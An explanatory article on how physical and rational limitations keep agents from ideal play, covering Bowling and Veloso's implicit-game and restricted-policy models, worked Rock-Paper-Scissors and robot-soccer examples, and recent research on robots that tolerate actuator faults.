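# How Real Agents Fall Short of Ideal Play: Physical and Rational Limitations

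## What does it mean for an agent to fall short of ideal play?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a robot or program that perceives its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts, usually to achieve a goal. Game theory and the theory of machine learning describe how an agent would play if nothing limited it. Real agents seldom play that way because motors fail, cameras miss things, and designers simplify tasks so that agents can learn them at all. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) calls anything of this sort a *limitation* and lists nine common kinds. Limitations matter in practice because many methods for learning among other agents assume that everyone plays as well as possible, and a limited player can look irrational under that assumption.

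### States, actions and rewards

To judge how well a robot soccer player is doing, we first have to define its task. A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment, including where the robots and the ball are and who has the ball. An *action* is something the robot can do next. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state.

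Bowling's doctoral thesis, *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (2003), uses a toy version of soccer on a grid of twenty cells. An attacker with the ball and a defender stand on different cells, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 states. Each turn, the attacker moves north, south, east or west, or stays put. The defender picks one of the same five actions at random, and the two moves take effect in random order. The attacker earns a reward of 1 for carrying the ball into the goal and 0 for everything else. If the attacker runs into the defender, it loses the ball and play restarts.

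Suppose the attacker steps towards a defender on the next cell. Half the time, the attacker moves first and loses the ball. In the other half, the defender moves first, but two of its five choices (staying put or trying to enter the attacker's cell) leave it in the way, which adds 0.2 to the probability of failure. The step therefore fails with probability 0.7. The defender's other three choices clear the path, with a probability of 0.1 each.

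A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The usual measure of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, E\{r_t \mid s_0, \pi\}$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $E$ is the average over all chance outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away counts for about 0.73 and a goal ten steps away for about 0.35. Michael Littman introduced the two-player version of grid soccer in 1994. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, he interprets the discount factor as the probability that the game continues after each move, which gives a player a reason to score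 soon.

For a single agent in a world that does not adapt to it, ideal play is a policy with the highest value. At least one such policy is always deterministic. The attacker on the grid faces such a world because its defender moves at random and learns nothing.

If the defender has goals of its own, the problem becomes a *stochastic game*. Each player in a stochastic game has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on all the players' actions. In two-player grid soccer, either robot may have the ball, so there are 760 states. The robot that scores gets 1 and the other gets −1, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the attacker's policy now depends on the defender's policy.

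### Best responses and the need for randomness

Rock-Paper-Scissors is a stochastic game with only one state, and it shows the difficulty with nothing else in the way. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always chooses Rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses Paper, and every other fixed choice has a similar answer. No policy is best against all opponents. What does exist is a *best response*, a policy that earns a player the most given what the others play. In symbols, write $V(p, q)$ for the value a player gets from policy $p$ when the others play $q$. Then $p^*$ is a best response to $q$ if

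$$V(p^*, q) = \max_{p} V(p, q),$$

where the maximum runs over every policy open to that player.

A player may need to randomise because opponents respond too. Suppose a player in Rock-Paper-Scissors chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4 a round. The opponent does not need to randomise, since always playing Paper is a perfect reply, but the first player can easily beat that reply after noticing it. Only a player who chooses each action with probability 1/3 leaves nothing to exploit, since every reply then earns 0 on average.

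When both players choose this way, neither can gain by changing policy alone. A set of policies, one per player, is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the others. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one such equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. Later mathematicians extended the result to stochastic games with discounted rewards.

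Equilibrium play may not be the most profitable play. Against the player who favours Rock, the equilibrium policy of playing each move a third of the time earns 0, while always playing Paper earns 1/4. Ideal play for one player therefore means a best response to what the others actually do. In an equilibrium, every player is best-responding at the same time.

Soccer players can also need randomness. Littman describes an attacker with a defender directly in its path. If the attacker always takes the same action there, a clever defender can block it forever. The attacker can be sure of an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

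Littman tested what happens to players that cannot randomise. He trained two players with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and then picks the highest. He trained two more with minimax-Q, his own variant, which prepares for the worst the opponent could do and can learn a randomised policy. All four won more than 99% of their finished games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two Q-learning players won none of their games, 5,500 in one case and 1,200 in the other, while the minimax-Q players won 35.0% and 37.5%. An ideal player could have broken even, and Littman attributes the minimax-Q players' shortfall to too little training. The Q-learning players lost because they could not learn to randomise, a weakness that showed only when they faced an opponent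 able to exploit it.

### What counts as a limitation

Bowling and Veloso define a limitation as "anything that can restrict the agent from learning or playing optimal policies". For example, a robot with a dead motor may be unable to play the optimal policy even if it is given that policy, and a fully working robot may still never learn it because of how its designer set up the learning.

In this definition, "optimal" has meaning only relative to a specified game. Bowling and Veloso imagine a league whose rules let robots drive at up to two metres per second, and a robot that cannot reach that speed. The robot may look broken to an observer, even though every part works. It would not have this limitation if the rules set a speed limit low enough for it to reach. For real robot soccer, Bowling suggests using as the baseline every physically plausible action that the rules allow. Each team's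 design restricts it to a small part of that set. For instance, a robot driven by two wheels cannot slide sideways as a robot with three suitably arranged wheels can.

Whether an agent falls short of ideal play depends as much on the reward as on the rules. A robot that always pushes the ball towards the opposing goal may be playing perfectly if the reward is for field position, but badly if it is only for goals. The judgment can also depend on the starting state. Theorists usually define an optimal policy as one that does as well as possible from every state. Bowling and Veloso require this only from the starting state, because a limited agent may have no policy that is best everywhere. If it has to act the same way in two situations, it may have to do worse in one to do better in the other.

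A limitation also doesn't always hurt the player, and it can even help. Suppose two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The first gets 2 if both choose Bach and 1 if both choose Stravinsky, the second has the opposite preference, and both get 0 if they choose different concerts. The game has three equilibria. In two of them the friends attend the same concert, and in the third each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3 and earns only 2/3 on average. If the first friend can only choose Bach, the second does best to choose Bach too, so the first gets 2. Bowling and Veloso point out that a restriction can never help a player in zero-sum games, or in team games where all players share the same reward.

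Bowling and Veloso sort limitations into two groups by origin. A *physical limitation* arises from how the agent interacts with its environment, and is often unavoidable. A *rational limitation* is one the designer chooses so that learning fits the available time or memory. "Rational" here means that the designer had good grounds for the compromise, not that the agent reasons badly. In their abstract, they call physical limitations "undesired" and rational ones "self-imposed". The distinction is debatable, because they count an emergency stop as physical even though a designer chooses that too.

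### Where the catalogue came from, and what is in it

Bowling credits the whole line of research to his years on Carnegie Mellon's robot soccer teams, which his thesis supervisor, Veloso, directed. The last team his thesis describes, CMDragons'02, played in the small-size league of RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. In that league, two teams of five robots chase an orange golf ball around a field of 2.8 by 2.3 metres, usually with a camera overhead and computers off the field choosing the robots' actions.

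The list developed over about three years. Bowling and Veloso (2002), a technical report from January of that year with the same title as the later article, has ten entries. The May 2003 thesis drops two of them, poor communication and bounded memory, and adds state abstraction. The 2004 article keeps the thesis's nine entries and its two mathematical models, one representing a limitation as a change to the game and the other as a reduction in the set of policies a player can use.

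| Limitation | Kind | Example from robot soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Broken actuators | Physical | A wheel motor dies and the robot can no longer turn left. |
| Hardwired behaviour | Physical | A built-in safety rule stops the robot whenever an obstacle comes too close, even when driving on would win the ball. |
| Poor control | Physical | The wheels slip, so a command to drive straight sends the robot off at an angle. |
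| State aliasing | Physical | The ball vanishes from the camera's view behind two opponents, and the picture is the same whichever of them has it. |
| Reward shaping | Rational | The designer adds a reward for moving the ball upfield, and the robot never learns to pass back to an open teammate. |
| Exploration | Rational | One turn in ten the robot tries a random action in order to learn from it, even in front of an open goal. |
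| State abstraction and options | Rational | The designer has the robot treat all positions in its own half as one state, or run a ready-made dribbling routine to the end before it chooses again. |
| Subproblems | Rational | The robot reuses a solution for getting the ball upfield at a moment when the match calls for keeping possession. |
| Parameterized policy | Rational | Twenty adjustable numbers fix the robot's choices in every state, and no setting of them produces the best policy. |

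A designer accepts the last five limitations because without them an agent often could not learn at all. Bowling calculates the size of the problem for Goofspiel, a two-player card game in which players bid cards from their hands to win cards from a deck. With the standard thirteen cards per suit, the game has about 10¹¹ states. One player's complete policy would fill roughly 2.5 terabytes, and trying every action in every state would take more than ten billion games. Two-player grid soccer has only 760 states and needs none of these shortcuts. Real soccer has continuous positions and speeds, so no table could list all its states.

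Several limitations usually act on a robot at once. In the small-size league, the ball can travel at five metres per second, and a camera taking thirty frames a second gives a team about eight frames to respond to a hard shot from midfield. Delays in the team's own system often use up half of them. The camera also often loses sight of the ball, and the team doesn't know before the match what the opposing robots can do. Mainly because the opponents' abilities are unknown, Bowling calls applying a theory of limitations to a full match "purely academic". He and Veloso tested their ideas on much smaller games, where they could impose one limitation at a time and work out exactly what it changed.

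## How can a limitation be written down so that its effects can be worked out?

Faults as different as a dead motor and a badly chosen reward can both leave a robot playing below its best. To compare their effects, Bowling and Veloso describe limitations in terms of a stochastic game. One model changes the game, and another removes some of the agent's policies.

### Changing the game

The *explicit game* is the game defined by the original rules and true rewards. An agent that plays it badly may still be playing some other game perfectly. Bowling and Veloso call that other game the *implicit game* if it is also a stochastic game and its actions are related to the original ones in the way described below. For a robot that can no longer turn left, the implicit game is soccer in which turning left is not one of that robot's actions.

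The implicit game has the same players and states as the explicit game, but it may have different actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A mapping written τ (the Greek letter tau) connects the two sets of actions. If the agent chooses action $\hat a$ in state $s$, then $\tau(s,\hat a,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ actually occurs. For a single agent, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in the implicit game is

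$$\hat T(s,\hat a,s')=\sum_{a}\tau(s,\hat a,a)\,T(s,a,s'),$$

where $T$ is the transition function of the explicit game and the hats mark whatever belongs to the implicit one. The sum runs over every action that might occur and weights each by its probability.

Take a robot in grid soccer that cannot move north, so that an order to go north leaves it standing still. Write $a^b$ for the broken action and $a^0$ for staying put. Then

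$$\tau(s,\hat a,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat a=a^b \text{ and } a=a^0,\\ 1 & \text{if } \hat a\neq a^b \text{ and } a=\hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward for choosing north likewise becomes the reward for staying put. Bowling and Veloso also give a simpler description, in which the implicit game is the explicit game without the broken action. The two descriptions are equivalent because a second way of standing still adds nothing to what the robot can do.

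Exploration needs a τ that involves chance. Suppose that with probability ε the agent ignores its preferred action and draws one at random from all the actions available, including the preferred one. If there are $|A|$ actions,

$$\tau(s,\hat a,a)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/|A| & \text{if } a=\hat a,\\ \varepsilon/|A| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With five actions and ε = 0.1, the preferred action occurs with probability 0.92 and each of the others with probability 0.02. Suppose the attacker is next to an open goal, the defender is too far away to interfere, and only one move scores. In the explicit game, that move always scores. In the implicit game, choosing it scores with probability 0.92, and choosing any other move scores with probability 0.02. An attacker that chooses the scoring move therefore plays the implicit game perfectly, even though it fails to score on 8% of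 such turns.

With $n$ players, each has its own mapping $\tau_i$, and the general definition multiplies them together:

$$\hat T(s,\hat a,s')=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i(s,\hat a_i,a_i)\Big)\,T(s,a,s').$$

Here $\hat a$ and $a$ stand for combinations of actions, one per player. If the attacker and the defender both explore at a rate of 0.1, both intended moves occur with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two robots' slips are independent in a given state.

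The definition ties the implicit game's transitions to those of the explicit game but puts no condition on the rewards. With a broken action or exploration, τ determines both the new transitions and the new rewards. Reward shaping changes only the rewards and leaves every action as it was. The model can cover shaping because it leaves the rewards unconstrained, but this also makes the model easy to satisfy. If every reward is 0, every policy is optimal, so calling an agent optimal in some implicit game means little until someone specifies the game.

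### Removing policies

The grid-soccer attacker that faces a randomly moving defender has 380 states and five actions, so a complete policy is a table of 1,900 probabilities. An unlimited attacker can produce any table in which the five probabilities for each state add up to 1. A limited attacker can produce only some of these tables, and they make up its *restricted policy space*. Bowling and Veloso write this set as $\overline{\Pi}_i$ for player $i$, a subset of the full set $\Pi_i$, and they require it to be non-empty and compact. Compactness here means that if a sequence of playable policies converges to some policy, the agent can play that policy too.

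This requirement guarantees that the agent has a best policy. Without it, a player might be allowed to play Paper with any probability below 1/2, but not 1/2 itself. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, a slightly higher allowed probability always earns more, so no choice is best.

An exploring agent's restricted policy space contains the policies that give each action a probability of at least ε/|A|. If an agent cannot randomise, like the Q-learning players in Littman's soccer experiment, its restricted policy space contains only deterministic policies, of which there are three in Rock-Paper-Scissors. No choice of τ reproduces this restriction to deterministic policies, because the players of an implicit game can randomise among their actions.

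Bowling's thesis gives another example. Many learning programs estimate how much each action is worth and then use a fixed rule to turn the estimates into action probabilities. If the program can store only approximate estimates, it cannot represent some combinations of values or produce the policies that would have followed from them.

Players in this model make a fresh random choice at every step. Bowling and Veloso do not consider players who pick a deterministic policy at random before the game and follow it to the end. A full description of such a player would need a probability for each deterministic policy, and the attacker has 5³⁸⁰ of them. Bowling and Veloso also find it artificial for a learning agent to commit to a policy in advance.

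### A player who must play Paper half the time

A version of Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how the models turn a limitation into numbers. One player picks a row of the payoff table and the other picks a column. Some limitation forces the column player to play Paper exactly half the time, but it may divide the other half between Rock and Scissors as it likes. If it never plays Scissors, its probabilities for Rock, Paper and Scissors are

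$$s_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0),$$

and if it never plays Rock they are

$$s_2=(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12).$$

Every other policy it can use is a weighted average of these two. The usual equilibrium policy, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is not one of them because it plays Paper too rarely.

The restricted policy space is therefore the set of all mixes of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Bowling and Veloso solve the game by treating $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the column player's only two actions, which turns the restriction into an implicit game. The mapping τ sends $s_1$ to an equal mix of Rock and Paper, and $s_2$ to an equal mix of Paper and Scissors.

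The row player's payoffs against $s_1$ are the averages of its payoffs against Rock and Paper, and its payoffs against $s_2$ are the averages of its payoffs against Paper and Scissors. The column player always receives the negative of the row player's payoff.

| Row player's choice | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against $s_1$ | Against $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |
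| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two columns are the payoff matrix of the implicit game. In both columns, Scissors earns the row player 1/2 more than Rock, so the row player should never choose Rock.

Let the row player choose Paper with probability $p$ and Scissors with probability $1-p$. Against $s_1$ it earns $p/2$ on average. Against $s_2$ it earns $-p/2+(1-p)/2$, which is $1/2-p$. The column player will pick whichever is worse for the row player, so the row player does best to make the two equal:

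$$\frac p2=\frac12-p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac13.$$

The row player's mix is thus (0, 1/3, 2/3), and it earns 1/6 per round.

Now let the column player choose $s_1$ with probability $q$ and $s_2$ with probability $1-q$. The row player's Paper earns $q/2-(1-q)/2$, or $q-1/2$, and its Scissors earns $(1-q)/2$. The column player limits its losses by making these equal, which gives $q=2/3$. To convert this back into ordinary moves, average $s_1$ and $s_2$ with those weights:

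$$\tfrac23\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)+\tfrac13\left(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)=\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac12,\tfrac16\right).$$

Against this mix, Paper and Scissors each earn the row player 1/6 on average, while Rock loses 1/3. Neither player can do better by switching to another policy it is able to play. Two unlimited players would each average 0 in equilibrium, so the restriction lowers the column player's average payoff by 1/6 per round.

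If the row player always chose Scissors, which beats Paper, the column player could put all its remaining probability on Rock and reduce the row player's average to 0. The row player prevents this by playing Paper, which beats Rock, a third of the time. The column player splits its free half two to one in favour of Rock over Scissors, because Rock beats Scissors, the row player's most common move. If it split that half evenly, the row player could earn 1/4 instead of 1/6 by playing Scissors.

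A column player without the restriction would change its strategy. Against the row player's mix, Rock and Scissors each earn the column player 1/3, while Paper loses it 2/3. Playing Paper half the time and Rock or Scissors the other half gives the loss of 1/6. The restricted player is therefore playing as well as it can in the implicit game but poorly in the explicit one. Bowling and Veloso also had two learning programs play this game, without telling the unrestricted one about its opponent's limitation, and the programs settled on the probabilities calculated above.

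### Which model fits which limitation

The half-Paper limitation fits both models, and so does any limitation that works only by changing which action occurs. In each state, the agent mixes the choices it has and τ turns them into ordinary actions. If the agent's policy in the implicit game is $\hat\pi$, an observer of the explicit game sees the policy

$$\pi(s,a)=\sum_{\hat a}\hat\pi(s,\hat a)\,\tau(s,\hat a,a).$$

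The agent's restricted policy space is the set of all policies it can produce in this way. This conversion explains most of the double entries in Bowling and Veloso's table, which marks a model if it describes a limitation "straightforwardly".

| Limitation | Implicit game | Restricted policy space |
|---|---|---|
| Broken actuators | ✓ | ✓ |
| Hardwired behaviour | ✓ | ✓ |
| Poor control | ✓ | ✓ |
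| State aliasing | | ✓ |
| Reward shaping | ✓ | |
| Exploration | ✓ | ✓ |
| State abstraction and options | | ✓ |
| Subproblems | | ✓ |
| Parameterized policy | | ✓ |

Reward shaping fits only the implicit game because it removes no policies. Suppose a designer adds 3 to a Rock-Paper-Scissors player's reward every time it plays Paper. The player now gets at least 2 from Paper, even when it loses, and at most 1 from any other move, so it will always choose Paper. It can still play Rock, unlike the half-Paper player, who cannot stop playing Paper however much it loses.

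A smaller bonus can't be described as a restriction by listing the policies that the player ends up using. That list would depend on the opponent, whereas a restricted policy space has to be fixed before anyone knows what the opponent will do. For example, a player who gets an extra 1/2 for Paper still does best to choose Scissors against someone who always plays Paper, and Rock against someone who always plays Scissors.

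State aliasing and state abstraction have the opposite problem. They are simple to write as restrictions on policies but can't be written as implicit games, where the agent makes a separate choice in each state. The mapping τ can change the result of a choice, but it can't force the agent to choose the same way in two states. If an agent cannot distinguish two states, or its designer has merged them, its action probabilities must be the same in both. Bowling and Veloso apply this restriction to aliasing only for agents without memory, since an agent that remembers what it has just seen may be able to work out which state it is in.

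Merging the two states into one would not rescue the implicit game, because Bowling and Veloso's definition requires both games to have the same states. Merging could also fail in practice, because what happens next may depend on which of the two original states the agent is in. A stochastic game requires the current state to be enough to determine the probabilities of the next state, and the merged state would then not be.

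The other entries that fit only restricted policy spaces also link the agent's behaviour in different states. If twenty numbers determine a robot's choices everywhere on the field, adjusting one of them to improve its shooting may also change how it defends. A robot that reuses the solution to a subproblem takes the action prescribed by that solution in every position the solution covers, and a robot running a ready-made dribbling routine can't reconsider halfway through.

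The boundary is less firm for subproblems than the table suggests. If a robot must follow one fixed solution throughout part of the field, τ can describe this by producing the prescribed action in those states whatever the robot chooses. The difficulty arises when the robot can choose among several solutions, because one choice then determines its actions in many states. In their 2002 report, Bowling and Veloso marked subproblems under both models. They gave hardwired behaviour and exploration only one mark each, and gave no mark to poor communication, an entry they later dropped. Poor control has one mark in the thesis and two in the article.

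### Why the starting state matters

Limitations that link states complicate the idea of a best policy. Suppose a soccer robot is about to shoot, and a defender covers either the left or the right side of the goal. A shot at the open side earns 1, a shot at the covered side earns 0, and play then ends. A robot without limitations always shoots at the open side, and this policy is best from both states.

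Now suppose that the robot's camera does not show the defender, so the robot must shoot right with the same probability, $u$, in both states. Its value is $u$ if the defender is on the left and $1-u$ if the defender is on the right. The first value is highest at $u=1$ and the second at $u=0$, so no policy that the robot can play is best from both states.

Choosing a starting state settles the matter. Say that play starts one step earlier, in a state $s_0$ from which the defender goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. With discount factor γ, the robot's value from there is

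$$V(s_0)=\gamma\,[0.7u+0.3(1-u)]=\gamma\,(0.3+0.4u).$$

The robot should therefore always shoot right. With γ = 0.9, this policy has a value of 0.63, compared with 0.9 for a robot that can see the defender. If the defender's probabilities were swapped, the robot should always shoot left. The best policy for a limited agent can depend on where play begins, even when the robot, the goal and the rewards stay the same.

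A robot with a dead motor does not face this conflict, because it can still choose separately in each state among the actions that work. If its opponents' policies stay fixed, it can combine the best remaining choice in each state into a policy that is best from every state. Bowling and Veloso judge a policy only from the starting state because some limitations link the choices in different states. They note that Richard Sutton and colleagues had to do the same in 2000 for parameterized policies. For agents that cannot observe the full state, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, defined the value of a probability distribution over states. The 70–30 split in the example is such a distribution, and $s_0$ is a way to build it into the game.

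The conflict comes partly from discounting, which gives extra weight to early rewards. Some of Bowling and Veloso's results also cover agents that maximise their average reward per step in an endless game. If play can get from any state to any other whatever policies the players use, the early steps do not affect that average. Every starting state then gives the same value, so a policy that is best from one is best from all.

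## What do broken actuators, hardwired reflexes and poor control do to an agent's play?

Broken actuators, hardwired behaviour and poor control interfere with how an agent's choices are carried out. State aliasing, the other physical limitation in the catalogue, affects what the agent can perceive. Such a fault in carrying out choices removes some of the agent's options, and it does more harm if the agent keeps playing as if it still had them. A penalty shoot-out with made-up numbers shows how much.

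A kicker shoots to the goalkeeper's left or right. The goalkeeper has to choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay put before it can see where the shot is going. The table gives its chance of a save.

| Goalkeeper's choice | Shot to its left | Shot to its right |
|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 60% | 0% |
| Dive right | 0% | 60% |
| Stay put | 20% | 20% |

A healthy goalkeeper should dive left half the time and right half the time. Wherever the kicker shoots, half of the dives go to the correct side, so the goalkeeper saves ½ × 60% = 30% of shots. It can't guarantee more, because against a kicker who also splits shots evenly between left and right, either dive saves 30% and standing still saves 20%.

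Now suppose that a motor fails, so that an order to dive left leaves the goalkeeper standing. It can still dive right with some probability $r$ and stand otherwise. Its chances of a save are then

$$0.2(1-r)\ \text{on its left},\qquad 0.2(1-r)+0.6r=0.2+0.4r\ \text{on its right}.$$

A kicker who knows about the fault will shoot left, and the goalkeeper's best response is $r=0$. It therefore never dives, even to its healthy side, and saves 20% of shots. Its right dive is as effective as before, but was only worth using when the kicker also had to allow for a left dive.

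If the goalkeeper ignores the fault and keeps choosing each dive half the time, it stands still for half the shots and dives right for the other half. It saves ½ × 20% + ½ × 0% = 10% of shots to its left and ½ × 20% + ½ × 60% = 40% of shots to its right. A kicker who notices will always shoot left, which cuts the save rate to 10%. The broken motor accounts for the drop from 30% to 20%, and the goalkeeper's failure to adjust accounts for the rest.

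These figures assume that the kicker finds out about the fault. Against a kicker who still splits the shots evenly, the goalkeeper could keep saving 30% by diving right every time. Even if it ignored the fault, it would save 25%. But always diving right would soon reveal the fault to the kicker.

### Robots with dead or weakened joints

Experiments on broken actuators usually involve no opponent. They test whether a robot can keep walking or finish a task, so they can show how much performance it loses by failing to adjust, but not how an opponent could exploit the fault.

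In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot in five ways, including removing a leg. Before the damage, a computer had simulated the intact robot and stored about 13,000 ways of walking, along with the speed it predicted for each. The damaged robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, revised the predictions for similar gaits and tried again. It found a working gait in less than two minutes, without diagnosing which part had broken.

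A robot that loses a motor in mid-stride may fall long before two minutes are up. More recent controllers therefore do most of their learning in advance, through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) on thousands of simulated robots with random faults. The controller may be given the location of the failed joint, infer it from how the robot moves, or use a single way of moving that works tolerably well with any fault.

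Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, gave each joint of a simulated robot a health value between 0 and 1 and multiplied the policy's commands by it. A joint with a health of 0.5 delivers half of each command. If commands can range from −1 to 1, the policy can still get 0.4 from that joint by outputting 0.8, but it can't get more than 0.5. A policy given a joint's health can recover part of the loss by increasing its commands, and other joints have to make up the rest.

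Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on each task. The first trained only on a healthy robot. The second trained with a range of faults but received no information about them. The third was part of the full system, which trained with the same range of faults, estimated each joint's health from the last ten observations and actions, and passed the estimates to the policy. The table gives some of the results with faulty joints. Walker and Cassie have two legs, and the Go2 has four.

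| Simulated task | Trained on a healthy robot | Trained across faults | Estimates joint health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (reward) | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2, flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with faults made little difference on most of these tasks, and on cube stacking the policy did slightly worse than the one trained without them. Estimating the joints' health helped much more. Estimating each joint separately also helped. When the researchers replaced the separate estimates with a single number for the robot's overall health, performance fell to 82% of the full system's. The full system beat the policy trained on a healthy robot in 84% of the fault conditions for Cassie and 82% of those for the arm.

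The policy without health estimates acted only on its current observation, so its lack of memory may explain part of its disadvantage. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, tested memory directly on Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. In their simulations, one of the robot's twelve joints, chosen at random, lost all power five seconds into a 25-second run. One policy received the identity of the failed joint as input. The others had to infer it from the robot's sensors, and the one that came closest to matching the informed policy's performance received the current readings and the previous two.

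Most of the benefit came from adding one set of readings from a fiftieth of a second earlier. A likely reason is that two sets show how a leg moved after a command, while one mainly shows where the leg is. The informed policy also received readings without noise, so its remaining lead overstates the value of information about the fault.

The robot's response depended on which joint failed. After a knee failure, it often switched to walking on three legs. After a hip failure, it could still use the injured leg, because the leg's other joints helped it balance. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle. When Gravina and colleagues cut the power to one of the real robot's knees as it walked on flat ground, it kept walking.

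If different faults call for such different gaits, a separate policy for each may help. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, built a controller for the Go2 in which a fault detector selects among specialist policies. They compared it with a single policy covering the same four conditions: no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. Across 8,192 simulated robots, the two controllers did about equally well with no failure, but the specialists' lead grew with the severity of the fault. It was largest when both hind legs failed, a condition in which the robot often has to drag its body along the ground.

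The specialists together have more parameters than one policy of the same design, which could explain some of their lead. But specialists with 32-unit layers roughly matched a single policy with 128-unit layers, so size is unlikely to explain all of it. The real Go2 also crossed rocky ground on three legs and flat ground using only its front legs.

Specialists have less data to learn from, because each uses only the simulated robots with its particular fault. With more than 16,000 robots and four conditions, each specialist had about 4,000. Four legs that can each work or fail give sixteen combinations, and partial faults would add many more.

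An arm makes balance harder because reaching can tip the robot onto its faulty leg. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) mounted an arm on a Go2 and trained one module to estimate which leg joint was faulty and another to adjust the body's posture. In simulation, the estimator found the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds. The researchers also ran 1,000 randomised trials and counted how often the robot stayed upright.

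| Controller | Weakened joint | Dead joint |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller with no provision for faults | 37.5% | 29.4% |
| New controller without the fault estimator | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| New controller without the posture module | 90.2% | 70.3% |
| Full new controller | 91.8% | 80.8% |

In the version without the estimator, the posture module still received the correct fault information, but the leg policy did not. This version performed poorly, which suggests that good posture can't make up for moving the legs as if there were no fault.

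Zhong and colleagues also ran 180 trials on the real robot, which had to pick an object up from the floor and put it on a table. It stayed upright in 164 of them and completed the task in 139. A third of the trials had a locked joint, a kind of fault that had not occurred in training. The robot trials did not include the other controllers, so only the simulations show how much each module contributed.

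These experiments support the goalkeeper example's distinction between losing an option and failing to adjust. A robot can recover much of the performance it loses when a joint fails, provided that its controller can detect which joint failed.

### A reflex that overrides the agent

An emergency stop resembles a broken actuator that fails only in certain states. Suppose a robot stops whenever an obstacle is too close, and write $N$ for the set of states in which this happens. In Bowling and Veloso's notation, with $a^0$ for staying put, the stop is

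$$\tau(s,\hat a,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in N \text{ and } a=a^0,\\ 1 & \text{if } s\notin N \text{ and } a=\hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Inside $N$, the robot's choice makes no difference. The stop can still change the robot's best choice outside $N$, because the robot may be able to avoid entering $N$.

In another made-up example, a robot chasing a loose ball can take a direct route past an opponent or a longer route around it. Without an emergency stop, the robot wins the ball 70% of the time by the direct route and 50% by the longer one. With the stop, the opponent comes close enough to halt the robot on half of its direct runs, and the robot then loses the ball. If the other direct runs succeed as often as before, it now wins ½ × 70% = 35% of the time by the direct route.

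The robot should therefore take the longer route and win the ball half the time. An observer who doesn't know about the stop may think this is a mistake, since the direct route is shorter and the motors work. An opponent that knows about the stop can halt the robot on every direct run by driving up to it.

Whether the emergency stop lowers the robot's average reward depends on how the rewards are set. Bowling and Veloso say that such reflexes prevent behaviour that is often unsafe but "potentially optimal". Suppose that driving on gives the robot a 70% chance of winning a ball worth 1 and a 10% chance of a crash with penalty $c$. The average reward for driving on is $0.7-0.1c$ and stopping earns 0, so an unlimited player would drive on if $c$ were less than 7 and stop if it were more. If the designer leaves crashes out of the rewards, the stop looks like a pure handicap, even though it protects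 an expensive machine.

The robot arm experiment involves such a trade-off. The controller's posture module replaces risky lean requests with safer ones, and a fixed rule then limits forward or backward tilt to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and sideways tilt to 0.2. In simulation with a dead knee joint on the front left leg, the module raised survival from 53.4% to 67.2%. With a weakened hip on the rear right leg, it reduced the space the arm could reach from 0.84 to 0.82 cubic metres without improving survival.

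The drop in performance was clearer on the real robot. With a locked joint and a table 90 centimetres high to reach, it stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials but placed the object in only 9. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the posture module, which kept the robot from tilting back far enough.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, offer a more general model of such overrides. The usual model of a single learning agent is a *Markov decision process*, a stochastic game with only one player, in which the action the agent chooses is the action that happens. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function

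$$P_A(a\mid \pi,s),$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The model covers emergency stops, human supervisors who step in, exploration and damaged actuators.

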